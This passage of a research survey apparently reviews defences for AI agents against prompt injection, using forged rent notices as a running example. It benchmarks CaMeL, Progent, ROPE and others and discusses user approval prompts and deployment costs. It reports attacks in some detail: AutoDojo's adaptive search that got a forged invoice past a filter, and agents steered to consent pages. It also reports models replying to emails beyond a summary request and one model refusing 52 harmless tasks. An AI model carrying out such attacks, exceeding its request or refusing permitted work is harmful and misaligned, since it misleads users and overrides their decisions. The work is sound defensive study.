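Narisetty and colleagues set out a protocol for a proper test, and the other studies suggest additions. The agents should run on strong current models, in tasks where attacks often succeed without a defence, so that a low success rate is evidence that the defence works. The attackers should know the code and the policy, and have hundreds of attempts per case, several fresh starts and, for open models, the weights. Some attackers should be people competing for money, since people found weaknesses that automated search missed.

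The attacks also have to target each design's assumptions. Attacks on CaMeL and FIDES have to include false values, forged origins, side channels and requests for approval that a user is likely to grant. Attacks on Progent have to target the policy writer and misuse calls that the policy already permits. A payment to the stranger's account should count as a successful attack whether an injected instruction or a forged notice caused it. Otherwise, the results would leave out attack B.

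Testers should report how often attacks succeed at several attacker budgets, along with the agent's utility and how many times it asked its user for approval, because an agent could stop every attack just by asking about every payment.

Even when a defence survives adaptive attacks, the testers only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", in the words of Nasr and colleagues. Defences outside the model have one advantage, because a proof can cover part of their security. For example, if code checks every payment against the landlord's saved account, testers can focus on how an account gets onto the saved list and whether an attacker can talk a user into adding one.

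## Tasks in which outside content has to decide the action

A rule about payments can be strict when the user has already decided whom to pay, but many requests leave such decisions to a document. A user might tell the assistant to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice or, in an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a recipe on a website. Text from an outsider then has to shape what the agent does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can't recognise hostile text by checking whether the text affected its behaviour, because legitimate evidence does so too. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks that depend on outside text the deepest open problem for defences outside the model, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks a defence can secure.

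### Refuse, ask or trust

Suppose the user says "do what the landlord's notice asks", and the notice in the mailbox is the forgery from attack B. Each architecture has three options:

| Defence | Refuse | Ask | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | The plan contains no payment, because the request mentions none. | The plan pauses after the agent reads the notice. | The plan allows whatever calls the notice requires. |
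| Labels | The check blocks the untrusted account number. | The user endorses the number. | The request counts as endorsing the notice in advance. |
| Permissions | The policy allows no payments. | The policy refers every payment to the user. | The policy allows a payment to any account. |

A trained model is in the same position. It can't do the task if it ignores instructions in the notice, but it pays the stranger if it follows them because the user said so. Delegation also blurs the difference between the two attacks, because if a line in the notice orders an extra payment, as in attack A, the user has arguably asked for that payment. Reading the notice more carefully helps only to the extent that forged notices differ from genuine ones.

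Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make a broader argument of this kind in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. An email may say that the head of department has approved a refund. An agent that disregards all outside claims will wrongly ignore the approval if it is real, but if the agent accepts such claims, an attacker can invent one. They conclude informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate actions.

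They also tested how models handle claims of authority, using 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other made an ordinary request. Two injection filters could barely tell the versions apart. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply to 54 per cent of the emails that claimed permission and 50 per cent of the others. A version trained with SecAlign replied to 88 per cent of the emails that claimed permission and 85 per cent of the others. The false claim made little difference, so the main failure was that both models went beyond the user's request.

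The argument applies to agents that can't check a claim, so it is a good reason to give them a way to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also recommend this.

### AutoDojo: more delegation, more successful attacks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much delegation helps an attacker. They sorted the user tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn into three kinds:

- In a fully specified task, the request gives the action and all its details, such as a new address written out in full.
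- In a value-open task, the request gives the action, but a detail such as the payee comes from outside content. Paying the bill in a named file is an example.
- In an action-open task, outside content decides what to do. The only one in the banking environment tells the agent to read a file of landlord's notices and "follow the instructions precisely".

Their attacker doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user will ask, and learns only how often a planted text succeeds. This is realistic, since a thief can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that fail. The score of a text x is

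S(x) = number of user requests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal after reading x

If eight different requests lead the agent to the same doctored bill, and the agent pays the attacker in three of those cases, the score is 3. The search starts with known attacks and ranks them by score. In each round, a language model uses the five best to infer what kind of defence might be in place and writes a new text, which the attacker then tries. After six rounds, the search returns the best new text.

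The researchers tested ten defences and five models in six simulated environments: banking, Slack, travel, GitHub, shopping and daily life. One of the defences was new. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only from sources that the user's request allows. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini in the three AgentDojo environments, with the success rate of AutoDojo's attacks in the middle columns. DataFilter is a model that deletes injected instructions from tool results.

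| Defence | Fixed attack, all tasks | AutoDojo, all tasks | Fully specified | Value-open | Action-open | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% | 63.2% |
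| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

With no defence or only a filter, attacks succeeded far more often when the user delegated more. One text that got past PIGuard was essentially the same as attack B. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the search had generated a plausible invoice with a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard found no sentence that looked like an injected instruction, so it passed the invoice on unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

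CaMeL resisted attacks best but completed the fewest tasks. Progent and DRIFT also resisted fairly well, partly by refusing. Ma and colleagues explain that these two allow only read-only tools on many action-open tasks. The drawback is clearer on AgentDyn, where GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 per cent of the tasks without a defence, 18.3 per cent with DRIFT and 6.7 per cent with Progent. With ROPE, it completed 43.3 per cent, and 2.9 per cent of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded. However, ROPE and AutoDojo share four authors, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

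The action-open column covers only four tasks and 24 attack cases, so 54.2 per cent means 13 successes. Progent let through 5 of the 24 attacks when the agent ran on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. AgentDyn has 12 action-open tasks, and the overall pattern was the same. Without a defence, AutoDojo's success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 26.1 per cent on fully specified tasks, 69.4 per cent on value-open tasks and 81.6 per cent on action-open tasks. In the daily-life environment, however, the rates were high for all three kinds of task.

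Some newer models resist most of these attacks without a defence. AutoDojo succeeded in only 1.8 per cent of cases against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, and in none of the action-open cases. But some of the attackers' goals are odd, such as a payment that mentions the user's favourite food, which may make the attacks easier for a model to detect than an ordinary-looking forged rent notice.

A determined attacker could probably do somewhat better than AutoDojo. Doubling the search to twelve rounds raised its success rate against PIGuard from 28.0 to 30.8 per cent. Adding feedback to the search on why each attempt had failed lowered the success rate to 23.4 per cent, because the new texts got past the filter but were less persuasive to the agent.

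### Asking the user to confirm

CaMeL, RTBAS and TMA-NM refer doubtful actions to the user, which helps only if the user considers the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the requested commands are probably safe, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users approve them without considering them.

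Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automatic classifier. But even if the true rate were several times higher, it would be poor protection. People seem to examine bigger decisions more closely, since users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submitted for approval. One well-timed question about a whole task may therefore protect users better than many questions about its steps.

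Many approval prompts also give the user very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much improved prompts help. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the raw invoices.

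| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact file, recipient or other values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those values, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, stating it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. Every second action these volunteers saw was unsafe, so people who rarely see an attack would probably be less alert. Yan's prompts also gave the recipient or amount in plain language, yet participants still approved many unrequested actions.

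In attack B, showing the exact account number helps only users who know the correct one, and a user who relies on the notice for payment details may not. The confirmation prompt could also show that the number came from an email and differs from the account that received last month's rent, which would at least give the user a reason to phone the landlord.

The agent must also be unable to answer the question itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) considers agents that control a browser where the user is already signed in. An attacker's text on one page can direct the agent to a service's consent page, where the agent can grant access that the user never mentioned. In another scenario, the user asks the agent to set up automatic notifications for an account without saying where to send them. The agent uses an address from the page, and the account's billing data goes to the attacker.

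### Authenticating the source

The forged notice fails if the assistant can establish that it didn't come from the landlord. ROPE builds on this idea. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model that sees only trusted information sets a rule for where each sensitive value may come from. Depending on the task, that can be the user's request, an authenticated source the request names, or protected records such as the user's past payments. Ordinary code then checks that the proposed value appears in full in a text from an allowed source.

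If the user says "do what my landlord's email asks", an account number can pass this check if it comes from the landlord's verified address, but not if the message merely displays the landlord's name. The ROPE paper explains that authentication alone isn't enough, because a signed advertisement does come from the advertiser, but the user never asked the agent to follow it.

An authenticated source can still pass on an attacker's text. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a legitimate system validly signed content that an attacker controlled, and four models attempted the hostile action in 62 to 100 per cent of trials. In the rent example, the stranger could write from the landlord's hacked mailbox. If the landlord forwarded a stranger's message, ROPE would apparently accept an account number quoted in it, unless it also tracked where the quotation came from. Confirmation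 from an independent trusted party, where one exists, would help in both cases. Many documents, such as scanned letters, have no sender that software can verify.

### Letting the document choose from a list

The user can also word the task so that the document decides less. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of telling the assistant to add an email to the calendar if it is a meeting request. Restricted answers like those in FIDES would be enough for this task. A stranger could then add a false meeting but couldn't send mail or money.

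ROPE has rules of this kind, which fix a value in advance or restrict it to a list. For the rent payment, a list of saved payees would stop attack B without relying on the user to notice it. A fixed list is therefore the most dependable of the three remedies when one can be used.

Even when an agent can choose only from a list of approved options, a false document can still make it pick the wrong saved payee or the worst of several approved suppliers. The list also excludes any option nobody anticipated, so it doesn't suit open-ended requests, such as carrying out the tasks in a manager's email.

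### Harm done by text alone

Suppose the assistant can't make payments. It reads the forged notice and tells the user that the landlord has a new account, and the user then pays the stranger manually. A check on the assistant's actions can't block this payment, because the user makes it.

People rarely notice when an agent has misled them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with deliberately compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the ranking of job candidates. In another, a tampered questionnaire distorted a medical report, and in a third, the agent inflated one travel option's price to favour another seller. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6 per cent of participants noticed anything questionable. An alert that interrupted the work raised this to 25 per cent. Technical professionals noticed problems slightly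 less often than other participants.

Designers of defences that control actions mostly treat harmful statements as a separate problem. CaMeL and ROPE exclude them, and Narisetty and colleagues class a harmful statement as a failure of content and a harmful action as a failure of authorisation. They also warn that unprotected text becomes a larger risk as people act on more of what agents write. Researchers who train models usually count a planted command to give a false answer as prompt injection, as in SecPO's medical case. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reject the division between instructions and data, and instead ask whether each flow of information is appropriate in its context.

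It seems best to distinguish prompt injection from ordinary misinformation by what caused the false answer. If a hidden command makes the agent misreport a document, that is prompt injection, and training can reduce it. If the document itself is false, the agent is repeating a lie that might have fooled the user directly. The agent may still make matters worse if its summary leaves out the suspicious email address that would have warned the user. A system that already tracks where content comes from could preserve that warning by writing "an email from an unverified address says" before the claim.

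Training a model to resist injections can make it less likely to report them. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told models to summarise emails and report suspicious content, ordinary Llama 3.3 reported 90 per cent of the injections and the SecAlign-trained version reported 55 per cent. Neither model obeyed any of the injections.

### Which tasks a defence can secure

How well present defences can protect the rent depends on what the user leaves open:

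| Request | Protection available now | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a stated amount to the saved account | Strong: code can check both values. | Someone changes the saved account. |
| Pay the saved account the amount in the notice, up to a limit | Strong for the payee, limited for the amount. | The landlord receives the wrong amount. |
| Do what the landlord's authenticated email asks | Good against forgeries, though the evidence comes mainly from ROPE's own team. | A hacked mailbox or a dishonest landlord. |
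| Do what an unverified notice asks | Weak: it depends on the user's confirmation. | The user approves the forgery. |
| Say what the notice means | Weak: training addresses only planted commands. | The user acts on a false statement. |

A developer can often move a task up this table by asking the user for one missing detail before the agent reads the notice. When that isn't possible and the loss would be serious, the assistant should prepare the payment and let the user send it after verifying the account with the landlord.

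## What the defences cost, and what deployed agents use

Defences outside the model have five drawbacks. The agent fails some tasks it could otherwise do, and it makes extra model calls, which take time and money. Somebody has to write and maintain policies and label the data from each new tool, and developers may have to rebuild the agent. Published comparisons mostly measure the failed tasks and the extra model calls.

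### Lost tasks, extra tokens and delay

These figures all come from AgentDojo, but the tests differ too much for a ranking:

| Defence | Model and conditions | Effect on tasks completed | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3, under attack | 84% falls to 77% | 2.82 times the input tokens, 2.73 times the output tokens |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, no attack | 84.3% falls to 50.0% | no overall figure |
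| RTBAS, with a model as screener | GPT-4o, no attack | falls by 10% | about 2.2 times the tokens and time, on banking tasks |
| Progent, designers' test | GPT-4o | almost none | not measured here |
| Progent, independent test | Qwen2.5-7B, under attack | 45.2% falls to 27.1% | about 15 times the model calls |

The CaMeL figures are the ones Narisetty and colleagues cite. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the same token ratios for the median AgentDojo task on GPT-4o, excluding the tokens that describe the tools, so the task and token figures seem to come from different models. The seven-point loss also depends heavily on the model, since the AutoDojo tests showed a fall from 66.7 to 26.3 per cent on GPT-4o-mini.

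The FIDES figures are averages over the four groups of tasks in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Hiding untrusted text in variables, with the policies off, lowered the average from 84.3 to 60.6 per cent. Turning the policies on lowered it by about 11 more points. Hiding the text therefore caused most of the loss on GPT-4o, and a model that handles variables better could recover some of it. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than an ordinary agent on GPT-4o and 16 per cent more on o1.

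Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS reduces task completion by only 2 per cent under attack, but attacks also make the undefended agent fail at some tasks, which narrows the gap between the two. With no attacker present, as is normal for most mailboxes, the loss was 10 per cent, or 7.4 per cent with the attention-based screener. RTBAS also raised the average cost of a banking task from 1.5 to 3.2 cents and its duration from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds. These increases matter little for a monthly rent payment, but they would matter for an agent that makes thousands of calls a day.

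### Counting the questions to the user

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that in such comparisons the defended agent fails a task whenever a policy blocks a necessary call, while the undefended agent may do anything. In practice, companies usually have a person approve an undefended agent's consequential actions, and the comparisons don't count that person's time.

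Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the questions. Let qᵢ be the number of calls in task i that the policy can't clear, each of which needs the user's approval. For n tasks,

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with at most k questions) / n

load = sum of qᵢ over the completed tasks

Suppose an agent completes two tasks without asking a question and a third after asking two, then fails a fourth after asking five. Its TCR@0 is 50 per cent, its TCR@2 is 75 per cent, and its load is 2. The load excludes the five questions in the failed task because the researchers assume a user would have given up on it, so it understates how often the agent interrupts people.

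Even simple labels cut the number of questions on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies, requiring it to justify opening a hidden text, and letting it ask the user to endorse a text once instead of approving each later action. Prudentia cut the number of questions by a factor of up to 1.9, and when no questions were allowed, it completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES.

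Endorsement lets a user approve an emailed list of ten chores by answering one question instead of ten. But if the email contains a hidden eleventh instruction, the user's single "yes" approves that too. In attack B, endorsing the notice would make the stranger's account number trusted.

How much a defence reduces an agent's task completion can depend largely on whether someone approves the agent's requests. *Flowsh* reports that its agent completed 88.2 per cent of a set of knowledge tasks when it could get approval and 58.8 per cent when every request was denied. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, completion fell only from 67.8 to 61.8 per cent.

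### Fitting a defence to an existing agent

Progent is the easiest of these systems to add. Shi and colleagues added it to two developer toolkits, LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, with a few lines of code. For OpenHands, a finished coding agent, they used the proxy. Attack success fell to around 1 per cent in each case. Narisetty and colleagues also list FORGE, a monitor with policies written in the logic language Datalog, as needing no change to the agent. They class RTBAS as a partial fit.

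CaMeL and FIDES replace the agent's planner. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because a generic proxy couldn't reproduce it without replacing its core. CaMeL also needs more documentation than an ordinary agent. Its model writes code to process a tool's result before it has seen one, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the result's format to every tool description. They consider this a modest job that developers do once per tool.

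Labelling data takes more work. The FIDES researchers wrote wrappers around AgentDojo's tools to label each field as the agent read it, and a company has to do the same for each new mailbox or supplier database it connects. A mistake can cancel the protection. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

The overhead of policies is the hardest to estimate, partly because tests often leave policies out. *MetaPI* (2026) ran CaMeL with a policy engine that allows every call, although a policy for that test environment existed. Peters-Gill and colleagues also set no policies, because any choice would have been arbitrary and would have determined the results. Such tests measure the overhead of a fixed plan, but a company that deploys CaMeL to protect payments also needs policies. Progent uses a model to write its policies, but its AgentDojo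 tests still started with a hand-written rule that allowed harmless read-only tools.

### AgentDyn: tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo probably understates how many tasks agents can no longer complete under these defences, because an agent can plan most of the benchmark's tasks from the request alone. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of the 97 tasks as requiring planning along the way. The FIDES researchers, using a different definition, classed about 20 as dependent on data.

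AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and pairs them with attackers' goals to make 560 security cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps and gives the agent 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. In every task, the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction that it comes across while working. The attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in a web page's advertising banner.

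The first three columns of figures show tasks completed without an attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Attack success, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 0.8% |

Ordinary steps cause the trouble. A bank emails a one-time code for a transfer of more than $500, and the agent must fetch it from the inbox. A shop sends the invoice as an attachment. GitHub rejects an upload with a message to download the latest changes first. CaMeL writes its program before any of this happens. Progent has trouble choosing the right permissions among so many tools, and its mistakes accumulate until it blocks almost everything useful. DRIFT allows some departures from its first plan but still depends on it.

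Ma and colleagues sorted the same tasks for their tests of ROPE, and CaMeL scored zero even on the 22 whose requests were fully specified. A task with a complete request can still fail if a new requirement appears midway, such as a bank asking for a code that nobody had mentioned. But CaMeL also needs to know the format of each tool's result in advance, so its score of exactly zero on every model may partly reflect how the researchers set it up.

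Progent's result may have a similar explanation. *Evolution Under Fire* reports that AgentDyn's ready-made adapter for a defence with model-written policies, apparently Progent, leaves policy updates off by default. If Li and colleagues used that setting, Progent could not have added permissions that a task turned out to need.

Two features of the test also make the defences look worse than they might in use. The researchers told every agent to finish without asking for confirmation, so agents could not check a doubtful call with the user, as they usually would. Some of the "helpful" instructions also closely resemble attacks. One web page offers half off the next purchase to anyone who enters the email address of their shopping account. In another task, a friend emails her username and password and asks for a light bulb. A defence that stops at either point loses a mark, though many users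 would be glad it did. AgentDyn shares three authors with DRIFT, the best of the three defences in the table.

AgentDyn is still good evidence that low losses on AgentDojo don't carry over to open-ended work. The trained model Meta SecAlign completed 55.0 per cent of the tasks and let through 9.0 per cent of these fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks on it succeeded 96 per cent of the time, so the fixed-attack result overstates its security.

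### Better planners and better policies

Defenders of these designs reply that the losses will shrink as models get better at planning within the rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues provide the best recent evidence. They compared teams of ordinary agents with teams of CaMeL agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and on their own version of AgentDojo:

| Model | AssetOpsBench, no defence | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | AgentDojo for teams, no defence | AgentDojo for teams, CaMeL |
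|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5's last two figures leave out the 52 of 97 harmless tasks that it refused, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

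On the AgentDojo tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 13 points and Fable 5 lost 7, compared with 40 for GPT-4.1 and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost only 14, but it completed few of these tasks even without a defence. The trend is weaker on AssetOpsBench, where Fable 5 lost 21 points, more than GPT-4.1. Whatever the model, most failures happened because a step became necessary only after the agent had seen a result, and the program had no branch for it. A better planner can anticipate more of these branches, but not all of them.

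*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) concludes that general-purpose agents must be able to revise both their plans and their policies as they work. It cites a fixed CaMeL policy for bank transfers that could still let an injection raise the amount.

*Trident* allows such revision and puts a number on the risk. Its planner never reads untrusted text. It may ask a quarantined model questions with a fixed set of answers, and each answer uses up part of a budget, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit, and a choice among eight suppliers costs three. A second budget covers signals an attacker could trigger, such as a failed query. If the budgets are β and σ, then for given trusted inputs and randomness an attacker can choose among at most

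2^(β+σ)

different courses of action. With budgets of four bits and two bits, that is 64. All of them must also pass the administrator's policy, so the attacker picks from a short list of permitted behaviours.

Trident's team built a new benchmark of 45 tasks whose next steps depend on outside content. Under attack, Trident completed 54 to 74 per cent of them, depending on the model, and on average did better than CaMeL, Progent and FIDES. An independent test would be more convincing, but the result suggests that much of the loss on open-ended tasks comes from allowing no changes to the plan.

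### What the companies have built

Companies have borrowed parts of these designs, and each product combines several views.

Google described its protections for agents in the Chrome browser in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025). The planning model reads web pages. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, sees a description of each proposed action but not the pages, and can veto an action that doesn't serve the user's goal. Google names the dual-model design and CaMeL as influences. Chrome also restricts which sites the agent may read and which it may click or type on. A classifier looks for injections, and Chrome asks the user before making a purchase or payment or visiting a sensitive site such as a bank.

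This design combines the second view's isolation with the fourth's limits, but has no fixed plan. It still depends heavily on the critic, which is itself a model. The critic should have a good chance of stopping attack A, because an extra payment doesn't match the user's request. In attack B, the rent payment would appear to match the request, so protection would probably depend on the user's confirmation. Both predictions are inferences from the published design.

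Microsoft's researchers created FIDES and Prudentia, but that doesn't show that Microsoft's main products use labels. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in the editor Visual Studio Code follows a simpler rule, under which it can call read-only tools without approval but needs the user's approval for the rest. In July 2025, Microsoft's security team described a broader set of defences that included spotlighting, an injection classifier, blocks on known ways of leaking data, and user consent, and it presented FIDES as research.

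OpenAI relies on trained models and limits such as Safe Url, and Codex adds its Guardian reviewer. In February 2026 OpenAI added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk. It switches off some features and restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker's site. This removes one part of Willison's trifecta, the ability to send data out. A stored page can still contain a false statement or a hidden command, and only the model can keep that text from affecting the answer.

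Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes a sandbox in which its coding agent, Claude Code, can run. The operating system lets the agent change files only in its working folder, and a proxy lets it contact only approved sites. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, making the agent more convenient despite the tighter restrictions. The sandbox can't prevent harm inside the folder, such as a hidden flaw in the user's own code. The user decides whether to allow actions outside the sandbox's limits, or a classifier does in auto mode.

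The documented memory controls mostly concern what the product remembers and where. ChatGPT's temporary chats neither use nor create memories. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project. Gemini tells the user when it saves something, and all three let users inspect and delete saved memories. A project boundary would keep a forged rent notice out of unrelated work, but the notice could still affect the rent payment, which belongs to the same project. None of these controls bases a memory's authority on its origin.

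### Whether the cost is worth paying

A benchmark average can't settle this for a particular company, because the answer depends on its tasks and on what a successful attack would take. A defence is worth its cost over some period if

f·h + q·a + c + s < n·(p₀ − p₁)·L

On the left, f is the number of extra failed tasks and h is the cost of doing one by hand; q is the number of extra questions and a is the cost of answering one; c is the extra computing; and s is the staff time for policies and labels. On the right, n is the number of attacks that reach the agent, p₀ and p₁ are their success rates without and with the defence, and L is the average loss.

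Suppose a letting agency uses an agent to make 1,000 payments a month (the numbers here are invented but plausible). Each month, the defence causes 70 extra failures that take five minutes each, 100 questions that take 30 seconds each, and ten hours of upkeep. That comes to about 17 hours, or $500 at $30 an hour, plus a little for computing. Preventing one stolen rent of $1,200 every two months saves $600 a month, so the defence just pays for itself. For one tenant making one payment a month, ten hours of upkeep would cost far more than it saves, and a saved payee with a spending cap is the better choice.

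The agency can measure most of the left side by replaying its own past requests with and without the defence. It should record how many tasks are completed for each number of questions it is willing to answer, and report the slowest run times as well as the median. It should also time how long it takes to add a new tool, which research rarely measures. The right side is harder to measure because the success rates have to come from tests with attackers who adapt to the defence, and p₁ has to include the forged requests that the agency's own staff approve when such requests are rare.
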